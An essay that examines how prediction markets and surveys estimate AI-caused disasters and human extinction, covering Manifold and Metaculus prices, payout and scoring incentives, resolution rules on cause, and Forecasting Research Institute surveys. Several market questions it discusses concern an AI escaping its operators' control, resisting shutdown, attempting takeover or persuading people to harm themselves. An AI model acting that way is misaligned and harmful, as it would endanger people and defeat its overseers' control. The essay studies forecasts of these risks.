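The 2% in the third row can be higher than the 1% in the second because a few thousand survivors might recover, although they would be close to the smallest viable population. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post from early 2025 comparing the two sites, cites a review of other species in which the median estimate of that minimum was 4,169.

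Manifold also has markets with a 2030 deadline. Yudkowsky's "AI doom market" stood at 21% in September 2023 and at 13% in early 2025, when a similar market by the user Martin Randall was at 5%. In June 2026, traders in a side market listed by Accrue put the chance that Yudkowsky's market would be back above 21% that summer at 12%. Some decline is normal because each year without a catastrophe leaves less time for one before the deadline. The price for the 2100 deadline hardly moved, from 12–13% in early 2025 to 14% in June 2026, although AI improved greatly in between.

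### Is "no" free money?

A commenter under *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* had seen people bet against AI extinction because it meant "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". If enough traders reasoned this way, their bets would push the price close to zero. That hasn't happened, probably mainly because traders have to wait so long to collect their winnings.

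At a price of 14%, a trader pays 86 mana for a "no" position that returns 100 in 2100. That is a gain of 16% over more than 73 years, or about 0.2% a year. Randall's 2030 market offered a better return in early 2025, but at a price of 5% it was still only about 1% a year. Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user who runs markets on AI deaths, makes this point in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*. "Yes" holders would be dead if they won, and "no" holders can earn more elsewhere, so the prices behave like opinion polls.

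If traders wanted a return of just 1% a year for locking up their mana, they would have had no reason in early 2025 to buy "no" on a 2060 deadline until the "yes" price passed about 29%, or on a 2150 deadline until it passed about 71%. The actual "yes" prices for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%, far too low for such traders to buy "no".

The flat prices are also odd as forecasts. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* takes them to mean that traders see little risk after 2060. But Metaculus forecasters who were asked when the last human would die, if AI caused extinction before 2300, gave a median of July 2046 and put a quarter of the probability after 2084. Those dates imply that the price for 2150 should be well above the price for 2060. It seems more likely that people enter roughly the same number whatever the deadline.

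Site policy also affects how much traders give up by waiting for a market to resolve, because Manifold has at times lent them mana against their positions. In a long-running Manifold market on one of Yudkowsky's bets, a trader joked that they were really betting on "whether we get to borrow fake money or not". When the price jumped back to about 95%, another trader took it as a hint that the loans were returning. Loans could raise the price even if no trader changed their view of the underlying question.

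### How a "yes" buyer can profit

Someone who buys "yes" can profit only by selling to someone else at a higher price. Yudkowsky designed his market around this constraint. It is due to resolve as "not applicable" in 2027, three years before its deadline, and return everybody's stake. Until then, profits and losses count towards a trader's wealth, so someone who buys at 13% and sells at 20% has more mana to use in other markets. This gives both sides a reason to trade, but they are predicting the opinion of future traders. If everyone expected the price to stay at 13%, it could stay there whatever the true risk was.

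*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* offers two explanations for the gap between Yudkowsky's 13% and Randall's 5%. The incentive to buy "no" may have lowered Randall's price, or Yudkowsky's followers may have found his market more easily and raised its price. The post adds that these followers might be better informed about the risk, in which case the higher price could be the better estimate. Because the two markets differ in at least two ways, comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to the incentive.

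Some people may buy "yes" without expecting a profit. Manifold argues that play money works because traders compete for prestige and a sense of progression, and it cites its accuracy on past questions. But a trader can win prestige among people worried about AI by publicly holding "yes" long before the market resolves. One long-standing user has also complained that a few very rich traders hold the prices of some extinction markets where they want them. Manifold's good record on elections and basketball is weak evidence about these markets, because the site can never check its extinction forecasts against a "yes" outcome.

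Under Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a commenter called such markets "mana-weighted polls". The description fits best where no answer can ever pay. Kendiukhov's busiest market asks how AI would kill everyone if it did, and the leading answer was a slow monopolisation of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic. (Another user has a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.)

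The same weakness lets contradictory prices persist. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* covers every cause, while Randall's market covers only AI. The first market's price should therefore be at least as high as the second's, but it was lower. A trader blamed the incentives and the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it.

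In an ordinary market, someone would profit from correcting this. Suppose extinction from any cause trades at 3% and extinction by AI at 5% (invented prices). A trader could buy "yes" on the first for 3 mana and "no" on the second for 95, and at least one would pay 100 whatever happened, for a profit of at least 2 mana. But the "yes" pays only if humanity goes extinct, when the trader can't spend the winnings, so the trader does better to skip it and keep the 3 mana. As a result, no one buys "yes" on extinction from any cause, though its price is too low, and few people bet against extinction by AI, though its price is too high, because the return is small and slow.

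The rules leave one way for "yes" bettors to collect their mana. Only biological humans count, so these bettors could in principle be paid if everyone had moved into computers by 2030.

Yudkowsky pointed out in a comment that asking about a smaller disaster doesn't remove the problem either. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur within three months. In March 2025 its probability was 5%, with seven traders. He thought that in most cases where AI did this, it would kill everyone, so traders could collect only in the narrower set of cases where half a billion people died and Manifold kept working.

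### Honesty without a reward

Forecasters on Metaculus lock up nothing, so they can enter a very low number at no cost. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the kind Metaculus uses, someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of

p·ln(q) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q).

A forecaster's expected score is normally highest when the reported probability, q, equals the probability the forecaster believes, p, so the rule rewards honesty. But nobody receives a score after extinction, so the term for that outcome disappears. The remaining term, (1 − p)·ln(1 − q), is highest when q is as low as the site allows. One forecaster half-jokingly concluded that the best strategy was to report the lowest allowed probability.

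Metaculus encourages people to report their true beliefs on such questions anyway. If humanity survives, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10% and says so scores only about 0.095 less than if they had reported 1%. That is about a seventh of the difference between a perfect forecast and a 50% forecast. Forecasters also won't receive the points until 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead. I expect few people to lie for such a small and distant reward, but they also have little reason to think hard about their answers.

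Forecasters do seem to have been careless. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found Metaculus forecasts that put extinction by 2100 at 0.3% but implied a 12% chance of losing 95% of the population. Both can be true only if such a collapse has at most a 2.5% chance of leading to extinction, but forecasters who answered that question separately in late 2025 put the chance at 22%. A Manifold trader found a similar conflict by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of early general AI to extinction after a population collapse. This gave a 3.6% chance of extinction by AI within the decade, while the site's direct forecast for the whole century was 1.4%.

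By October 2025 the numbers fitted together much better. Multiplying the last three rows of the table gives a 2.3% chance that AI kills at least 95% of people in a catastrophe this century. If 22% of such collapses led to extinction, that would add up to about 0.5%, comfortably below the 1% for all causes. (Multiplying medians from different groups of people is only a rough check.)

The change came from the questions about AI. In October 2024, when Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* page showed 368 forecasters, the estimated chance that AI would be the main cause of a catastrophe was 35%. On Metaculus, it was 32% in March 2025 and 25% that August, before rising slightly. The estimated chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people fell further, from about half to a quarter.

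That second estimate rests on few people. It fell from 57% to 45% between two readings in December 2024, while the number of forecasters rose only from 230 to 241. Forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers in the later reading ranging from 13% to 86%. The combined figure can therefore shift a lot when a few people change their minds or stop taking part.

How the site combines forecasts also affects how likely extinction appears. In October 2024, the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had 70 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. Most forecasters thought extinction very unlikely, but a minority must have thought it quite likely.

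When forecasters answer honestly but get no reward for it, the result is roughly a survey of people who chose to take part. A forecaster's record on other questions is some evidence of general skill, but nobody can have a record of being right about extinction. Manifold's 14% may be higher than Metaculus's 2% partly because pushing down the Manifold price ties up mana for decades, while a Metaculus forecaster only has to type a smaller number. The two sites also attract different people, which could explain the gap too.

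### Betting on what other people will think

Other Manifold markets resolve according to somebody's opinion about the risk, so traders on either side could live to collect their winnings. One is *If humanity survives to 2100*, whose creator promises to poll philosophers, superintelligences and other experts in 2100. The poll will ask what probability people should have given in 2023 to smarter-than-human AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. In September 2025 the market stood at 38%, with 17 traders.

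A trader objected that hindsight bias would be enormous. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much hindsight bias. But even unbiased experts would lower the number, because they would exist only in worlds where humanity survived.

Suppose that in 2023 there was an even chance that AI was easy to control, with a 5% risk of doom, or hard to control, with a 65% risk. The right estimate in 2023 was 35%. Humanity survives more often when control is easy, so 73% of the surviving worlds are easy ones. If the experts in each surviving world report the risk they now know it faced, their average answer is about 21%. They could avoid this underestimate by setting aside everything learned after 2023, but traders would have to trust people not yet born to do that.

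The market also takes 75 years to resolve, and its author may well be dead by then. When asked about this, the author said that whoever is in charge should run the poll as similarly as possible. A related market on what survivors will say the odds were in January 2024 had three traders in June 2026, according to Accrue.

Questions about surveys of AI researchers settle much sooner. Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* resolves to the median answer in the latest survey at a major AI conference by June 2025. In February 2026 it had 14 traders and an expected value of 23%, although its description gives the 2022 median as about 5%.

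One user explained why so few people bet. If the realistic range is 5–35%, the most anyone can win is small compared with the mana they must commit. When the market is at 23%, a bet on a higher number costs 23 mana and returns 35 if the answer is 35%, a gain of 12. A bet on a lower number costs 77 and returns 95 if the answer is 5%, a gain of 18. So even a trader who was sure the answer would be 5% again could earn a return of only 23%, and would earn less if it came out at 10%. The user suggested a winner-take-all market on whether the median would be above or below some number.

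*The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (DismalScientist, 2024) used that format, with a threshold of 5%. On Manifold, it had 29 traders and a price of 64% in March 2026, and 49 traders and a price of 69% in May. It attracted more interest than the other survey market, though some of its traders were bots.

The bots spotted serious problems with the question. The survey's median had been exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and exactly 5% would resolve "no". Respondents may have picked 5% as a round number for "small but not negligible". Another question in the same survey, about humans losing control of AI, had a median of 10%. It was also unclear which survey counted as the next one until the question's author chose the unpublished 2024 survey and extended the deadline. A price of 69% therefore depended on how worried researchers were, how they rounded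 their answers, and how the author interpreted "next".

Manifold's *P(Doom)* market on Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, resolves to the next specific probability of doom he states in public. A range wider than 15 percentage points doesn't count, and a narrower one counts as its midpoint. If he dies without giving a new number, the market resolves to his earlier 20%. Traders can settle this without much argument, but they are only predicting what Bengio will say, and he could simply tell them. Reciprocal scoring, in which researchers reward forecasters for predicting another skilled group's forecast, is a more careful version of the same idea.

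## Questions about a billion dollars or a hundred deaths

A question about a smaller disaster largely avoids the payment problem. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, the user Oleg Eterevsky asks whether a single AI incident will do at least $1 billion of damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths would be enough, as would 60 deaths plus $400 million of other damage. Traders can bet on a separate deadline at the end of each year up to 2030.

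Most of the rules concern cause. The incident must result directly from an AI system's decisions, actions or output, and must not have been going to happen without the system. The system must be "a sufficiently advanced AI model", which rules out ordinary software bugs and narrow programs such as speech recognition. An aircraft flown by AI crashing, a building designed by AI collapsing, or a chatbot persuading 100 people to kill themselves would all count. Harm would not count if people caused it using AI merely as a tool, as they might use Photoshop.

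Falls in share prices generally don't count either. Without that exclusion, the question might have resolved in early 2025, when the success of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced the value of technology shares by about $1 trillion.

Eterevsky promised not to bet, and to cancel the contract if an incident fell somewhere between AI as a tool and AI in charge. Cancelling sounds cautious, but it changes what the price means. Traders get their mana back when Manifold cancels a contract, so they should only care about the cases where it stands. If b is the chance that borderline incidents, and no clear one, happen by the deadline, then

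chance of a clear incident = price × (1 − b).

If traders see a 10% chance of a clear incident, a 20% chance of borderline ones only, and a 70% chance of neither, the price should be 10/80, or 12.5%, because borderline cases cancel the market. One trader asked Eterevsky to settle those cases at a percentage instead, since cancelling would take back profits people had already made. Eterevsky replied that 50% might be possible, which would raise the price to 20% given the same beliefs.

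A borderline incident could also distort the prices of contracts with later deadlines. Each contract covers everything up to its deadline, and Eterevsky said a year would be cancelled if there had been borderline incidents but no clear one. Taken literally, this rule means that after a borderline incident in 2026, the contracts for 2027 to 2030 could no longer resolve "no". They would pay "yes" after a clear incident and return everyone's mana otherwise, so their prices should jump towards 100% even if a clear incident had become no more likely. Most traders have probably not thought about this, but if they had, and saw a 50% chance of reaching the end of 2030 with only borderline incidents, a price of 71% would imply a 36% chance of a clear one.

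### Yearly risk from a ladder of deadlines

On 30 October 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of an incident by the end of that year at 8%, rising to 71% by the end of 2030. Prices for a series of deadlines also imply a risk for each year, given that nothing has happened before it. If P(t) is the price for the end of year t, then

risk in year t = (P(t) − P(t−1)) / (1 − P(t−1)).

For 2027, this is (45 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 27%. The table applies the formula to prices from April and October 2025, ignoring cancellations.

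| End of year | Price, April 2025 | Implied risk that year | Price, October 2025 | Implied risk that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | | 8% | |
| 2026 | 34% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% | 45% | 27% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% | 54% | 16% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% | 62% | 17% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% | 71% | 24% |

Taken literally, the April prices mean that 2029 would be unusually safe and 2030 more than eight times as dangerous. It is hard to think of a reason AI risk would follow this pattern, and probably nobody had paid much attention to the 2029 contract. If the risk were the same in both years, its price should have been about 63%, and by October it had risen to 62%. Each price in the middle of the ladder affects two of the yearly figures, so a price that is too low makes one year look too safe and the next too dangerous.

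Trading was thin. Manifold's six prices were the same in July as in April, and users had traded only about 100 mana between those months. If the risk was steady and no incident occurred, the 2025 price should have fallen from 15% in April to about 10% in July and 4% by the end of October. The actual October price of 8% would amount to a 39% risk over a full year, about twice the implied figure for 2026.

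Between July and October, the market gained one trader and about 1,100 mana in trading volume, only slightly more than the 1,000 mana Manifold offers new users. Even so, four of the six prices changed.

Averaging over several years removes much of this noise. The implied risk for 2026 to 2030 averages about 19% a year in the April prices and 21% in the October prices. These averages reasonably summarize what about 70 people thought, but the 27% for 2027 doesn't show that anyone expected that year to be especially dangerous.

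A market on a smaller loss had the same weakness in 2026. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* asks whether an AI system will escape its operators' control during the year and do more than $100 million of damage. The price was 22% in April, with 23 traders, and 25% by May, according to Manifold, after three more people had joined and users had traded roughly 100 mana. An AI wrote the market's description, which counts economic harm from "market disruptions" as damage, so a crash in share prices that Eterevsky would ignore might count here.

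Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* uses the same thresholds as Eterevsky's market, 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but an event with 60 deaths and $400 million in damage would meet neither. In January 2025, the forecast from its 136 forecasters was 80%, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 67% to 85%. Extending the Manifold ladder by a year, assuming a 20% risk in that year, gives 77% by the end of 2031, which is close to the Metaculus forecast.

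The two forecasts agree even though the questions' rules differ. The Metaculus question excludes disasters that a person ordered an AI to cause and disasters that resulted from negligent supervision. Eterevsky would count the second kind, and also the first if the person left the planning to the AI. Metaculus forecasters may have been more worried, which would offset their stricter rules. But it seems at least as likely that many people on both sites forecast from the question's title and paid little attention to the exclusions.

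Questions about disasters of this size do at least get settled. In May 2023, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely blame such a disaster on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved "no" in January 2025. A "no" would have been likely even if the true chance had been 10%, so this result is little evidence of the forecasters' skill, though results from a few hundred such questions would be strong evidence.

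### Whether worse disasters have lower prices

A disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so a consistent forecaster can't give the larger toll a higher probability. Some prices on Manifold appear to break this rule. In early 2025, traders gave a 32% chance to an AI disaster before 2030 that killed a million people or did $100 billion of damage. Another question, covering only a million deaths and with a deadline ten years later, stood at 25%.

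However, these questions cover different events. The first counts financial damage and deliberate misuse of AI. The second counts only deaths, and excludes cases where the AI was correctly following an authorised person's orders.

The ratio of dollars to deaths also matters, because an event only has to meet the easier of the two thresholds. A million deaths or $100 billion is $100,000 per death, so that question is mostly about money. In October 2025, the related questions listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's included a harder version of the Metaculus malfunction question, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. It had 41 forecasters and stood at 40%, up from 25% early that year. Its death threshold is 10 times the original's, but its dollar threshold is 200 times the original's. The harder version is therefore mainly about deaths, and the drop from 80% to 40% doesn't show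 how much less likely forecasters think a disaster ten times worse is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shifts the emphasis further toward deaths, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion.

Isolating the effect of severity requires questions that are otherwise identical. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* is part of a series that uses the same rules at eight levels of severity.

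| Deaths before 2040, at least | Price | Share of the price one row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | |
| 1,000 | 60% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 81% |
| 1 million | 25% | 86% |
| 10 million | 18% | 72% |
| 100 million | 16% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 44% |

With the wording held fixed, the price falls at every step. *The curve of AI death*, by the series' author, argues that deaths from AI should roughly follow a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars do. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the probability by the same fraction. Here the fraction averages 71% but varies from step to step.

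The post contrasts this with a view it describes as implausible, that AI will harm a few people in car crashes and hacks and then, within a few years, kill everybody at once. If traders held that view, the prices for 10,000 deaths and a billion deaths would be almost equal. The actual prices are 36% and 7%, which suggests that traders expect disasters of intermediate size. But the payment problem may make the price for a billion deaths too low as a forecast.

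The prices also imply that if an AI disaster kills at least 100 people before 2040, there is about a one-in-three chance that one kills at least a million. The top price affects an estimate of average deaths more than all the others together. A 7% chance of at least a billion deaths contributes at least 70 million expected deaths, while the other questions add a minimum of about 9 million. The question on 10 million deaths had nine traders and 262 mana of trading, so it would be rash to use these prices for anything that depends on the chance of extreme death tolls.

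A companion series with a 2029 deadline had less consistent prices. In early 2025 its price for 10,000 deaths was 56%, one point above its price for 1,000 deaths. That was also 20 points above the 36% price for the same number of deaths by 2040, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. A trader could have bought "yes" for 2040 at 36 mana and "no" for 2029 at 44, for a total of 80. The first would pay 100 if such a disaster happened before 2029 and the second would pay 100 if it didn't, so the trader would get back at least 100 within about four years.

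Both bets in this trade can pay a living person, unlike the similar trade on extinction described earlier, in which one bet could pay only when everyone was dead. The incentive to trade was therefore sound, but people had not acted on it. Each of the two 2029 markets had fewer than 15 traders, and even a small purchase might have moved the prices enough to remove most of the profit.

### A plague and a power cut

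Whoever resolves a question about a smaller disaster has to decide whether AI caused it, which can be difficult in cases such as an engineered plague or a fault in a power grid.

The creator of the 2040 series has not decided whether plagues designed with AI help would count, and calls it "shameful for a market maker to have big ambiguities" in *The curve of AI death*. The creator also considers synthetic plagues a massive risk, so the gap in the rules covers one of the main things traders are betting on. Yudkowsky raised the same issue under the Manifold market on AI killing more than 5% of humans before 2030. He thought this would most likely happen through somebody using an AI below superhuman level to build a pandemic, and asked, "Would that even count?"

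The missing rule could greatly affect the price. Suppose traders think there is a 20% chance that a plague designed with AI help kills 10 million people before 2040, and an 8% chance that AI kills that many in some other way (ignoring the chance of both). If they think the author is equally likely to count the plague or not, the price should be 18%, which is the actual price. Traders who expected no such plague and gave the other routes an 18% chance would pay the same.

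Eterevsky gave more definite answers, but they conflict. Eterevsky first said that a bomb terrorists built with ChatGPT's help would count if ChatGPT had invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion, but not if the terrorists could have followed a manual. Eterevsky later said that AI used as a "research assistant", without overall control, would not count. A plague that scientists planned and an AI made far deadlier would count under the first answer but not under the second.

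The first test also requires somebody to know what would have happened without the AI. If a group had a 10% chance of making the plague with AI and would have had a 2% chance without it, then if the group succeeded, there would be an 80% chance that it needed the AI. That might be enough for a "yes", but nobody could measure either number, and the investigation could take years. According to Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Eth*, a Manifold question on whether a laboratory leak caused an Ebola outbreak in 2021 was still open in June 2026.

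Time limits can unintentionally determine which disasters count. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, copied from a set of forecasting questions by Nicholas Carlini, requires the harm to happen within three days. A plague would almost certainly spread too slowly to count, even if AI had clearly caused it.

Power cuts happen fast enough, and they fit what forecasters expect, since respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as likely sources of a major AI disaster. A comparable real case came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. A trader wondered whether ChatGPT had written the bug. Eterevsky hesitated to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed, edited and submitted, because many programmers use smart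 autocomplete and nobody blames it for their bugs.

By that reasoning, a blackout caused by AI-written code would probably not count if an engineer had approved the code. As AI writes more of the world's software, this exclusion could cover most AI-caused failures, because a person may have approved the code behind them, perhaps without reading it carefully.

Suppose that an AI system runs the grid and wrongly cuts the power while operators neglect their required checks. The blackout does $3 billion of damage and kills 40 people, which comes to $3.4 billion under Eterevsky's formula. When a trader described a similar lapse in supervision, Eterevsky called it "a clear YES". On Metaculus, the same blackout would not count because the operators were negligent.

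Two other markets have stricter wording intended to settle what counts as caused by AI. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* requires 500 deaths by 2028 and excludes intentional acts, human error, and cases where AI was only a contributing factor. It also excludes "secondary effects", which could rule out many deaths in a long blackout, such as those of patients whose equipment stops working.

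Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* resolves "yes" if an official report or a major news organisation credibly finds that the use or misuse of an AI system was a primary cause of the deaths. Leaving aside the number of deaths, the rules would treat the two cases roughly as follows.

| Question | Plague that people designed with AI help | Blackout caused by an AI controller that operators failed to check |
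|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or 100 deaths (Manifold) | Unclear, because two rulings conflict | Yes |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion (Metaculus) | No, if the AI worked as intended | No |
| Deaths before 2040 (Manifold) | Author undecided | Probably yes |
| Accident killing 500 (Manifold) | No | Doubtful |
| AI blamed for 1,000 deaths (Manifold) | Yes, if a report says so | Yes, if a report says so |

The last approach is the easiest to apply, and it gives traders something they can look up. But its price forecasts what investigators and journalists will conclude, which depends partly on who investigates and what the company discloses. A government that had bought the faulty grid controller might prefer a report that blamed the operators. This drawback seems acceptable, since the alternative is usually one anonymous user's opinion. In a Manifold market on which company's AI would be responsible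 for 5,000 American deaths, the creator simply warns in the rules that deciding this "involves judgment calls by the creator".

### Who takes part

If people avoid extinction questions because they can't collect their winnings, large-loss questions should attract more traders. The table compares questions of both kinds on the two sites. The June 2026 figures come from Accrue's list of Daniel Eth's markets and its *Markets by James Dillard*.

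| Kind | Question | Deadline | Price or forecast | Participants | Mana traded | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-loss | Manifold: AI incident does $1 billion of damage or kills 100 | End of 2030 | 71% | 71 | 5,068 (all deadlines) | October 2025 |
| Large-loss | Manifold: failed AI takeover or escape from shutdown kills over 100 | Before 2050 | 27% | 54 | About 3,000 | June 2026 |
| Extinction | Manifold: AI wipes out humanity | Before 2100 | 14% | 814 | 4.2 million | June 2026 |
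| Large-loss | Metaculus: AI malfunction kills 100 or does $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% | 141 | None | October 2025 |
| Extinction | Metaculus: humans extinct five years after general AI | Five years after it arrives | 2% | 142 | None | October 2025 |
| Large-loss | Metaculus: AI malfunction kills 1,000 or does $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% | 41 | None | October 2025 |
| Near-extinction | Metaculus: AI cuts the population below 5,000 | Before 2100 | 2% | 76 | None | October 2025 |

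On Manifold, the extinction market has more than 11 times as many traders as Eterevsky's market and over 800 times as much trading, though this isn't the amount at stake because the same mana can change hands many times. On Metaculus, the questions about 100 deaths and about extinction after general AI have almost identical numbers of forecasters, while lbiii's question on near-extinction has nearly twice as many as the harder malfunction question. Evidently, a question doesn't attract many participants just because those who correctly predict the disaster could survive it. Under the question on 10 million deaths, a commenter wrote that markets like it "should replace the tired" ones on AI wiping out humanity, but only nine people had traded on it.

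These comparisons can't show that people prefer betting on extinction, because the questions also differ in topic, age, promotion and deadline. Topic alone probably doesn't explain the gap on Manifold, since Eth's market is also about AI takeover and has only 54 traders, but age and publicity might. On Metaculus, jzima's question on extinction from any cause, which opened in 2017, has about 12 times as many forecasters as the question on extinction after general AI, which opened in 2024. Participation there therefore varies more among extinction questions than between the two kinds of question.

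The 2029 series comes closer to a fair test because only the number of deaths changes between questions. In early 2025, its question on 100,000 deaths had 28 traders, while those on larger and smaller disasters all had fewer than 15. Participation neither rose nor fell steadily with severity, so something else, perhaps a link from a popular post, must have drawn people to that one question. To measure the effect of severity, a site could publish an extinction question and a large-loss question on the same day, with the same author, deadline, subsidy and rules on cause, and show each to a random half of its users.

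## Surveys and AI forecasters: how the answer changes with the question

Survey researchers have come closer than the forecasting sites to an experiment on how the question affects the answer. They can ask the same people about disasters of different sizes, or ask for the same probability in two forms. The differences between the answers help show how much an estimate depends on the question.

### The tournament of 2022

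The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and experts, mostly in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Posts that the institute wrote with Bridget Williams and Rose Hadshar are inconsistent about which group had 80 members and which had 89. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and revised both while arguing in teams.

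The table gives the main medians, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

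Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. Experts' probability was about twice that of superforecasters for catastrophe, six times for extinction, and eight times for extinction by AI. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe suggests that experts expected about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about 11%. A good part of the disagreement was therefore about whether a catastrophe would also kill the last survivors, some of whom live in places that are very hard to reach.

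The sample may have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement said that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The commenter suspected that experts who stay in such an odd project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. That seems plausible, though nobody has tested it.

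The institute paid participants for persuading each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side. They suspect that people looked for evidence confirming what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they couldn't soon be proved wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI becomes far more capable could consistently make the same forecasts. The institute later searched for near-term questions on which the two sides would disagree.

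### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasters, including those on Metaculus, can't expect a useful reward for predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two coauthors, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a way around this. Researchers reward each forecaster for predicting another skilled group's answer, and can pay as soon as that group has finished.

Suppose a forecaster predicts x, the other group's median turns out to be M, and the penalty is (x − M)². The forecaster minimises the expected penalty by setting x to the value they expect M to take. Someone who expects the other group to get the risk right, give or take some random error, should therefore predict their own estimate of the risk. They also have a reason to study the evidence, because the other group is presumably studying it too.

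This argument fails if the forecaster expects the other group to be wrong. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but expects everyone else to say 1% should predict 1%. If both groups earn money only for matching each other, they can settle on 1% and score perfectly, even if everyone privately believes 20%. Reciprocal scoring can show that someone understands what informed people think, but it can't show that those people are right.

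In the tournament, participants gave their own probabilities and predicted other people's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of nearer events such as a small pandemic, and good guesses about others' guesses. Participants therefore earned nothing directly for their own extinction estimates, and the medians in the table are survey answers from people who had spent months on the subject.

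Participants who predicted others' views best also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could arise even if the lower numbers are no more accurate, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated everyone else's worry. In a group that mostly gives low probabilities, the less worried members will therefore tend to predict the others' views better, whatever the true risk. If the group's median is 1%, a member who believes 0.5% and guesses that the others do too is wrong by half a percentage point, while a member who believes 20% and guesses 10% is wrong by nine points, despite having made a bigger allowance for other people's views.

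### One in thirty million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were well above the superforecasters'.

In a follow-up, the institute asked respondents from the same sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". It also showed them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

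The estimated chance of extinction from AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, expected deaths fall from more than 160 million to about 270. A government would treat AI as one of its most urgent problems if it relied on the percentages, but as a smaller concern than lightning if it relied on the odds.

The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. One commenter on the tournament announcement thought the rare examples were mainly responsible. Another thought the effect would persist with few examples, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. The commenters also suggested a better experiment, which would separate the two changes by showing some people rare events in percentages and others common events in odds.

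I doubt most respondents held either belief before someone asked. They probably thought extinction by AI was possible but very unlikely, then looked for a number to express this on the scale they were given. That number is a low whole number on a percentage scale, but one in some number of millions when respondents have first read about lightning and presidents.

It matters more whether the format has a similar effect on experts, since people usually quote the experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a hundredth of the effect would be a factor of 6,000. The experts were also given examples, because the tournament's briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them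 exactly 5%.

### Fifty deaths or 800 million

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its core as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked all three groups whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

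In the same survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050. The respondents, date and deadline were the same, so a newspaper could truthfully report either that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or that they think it is very unlikely.

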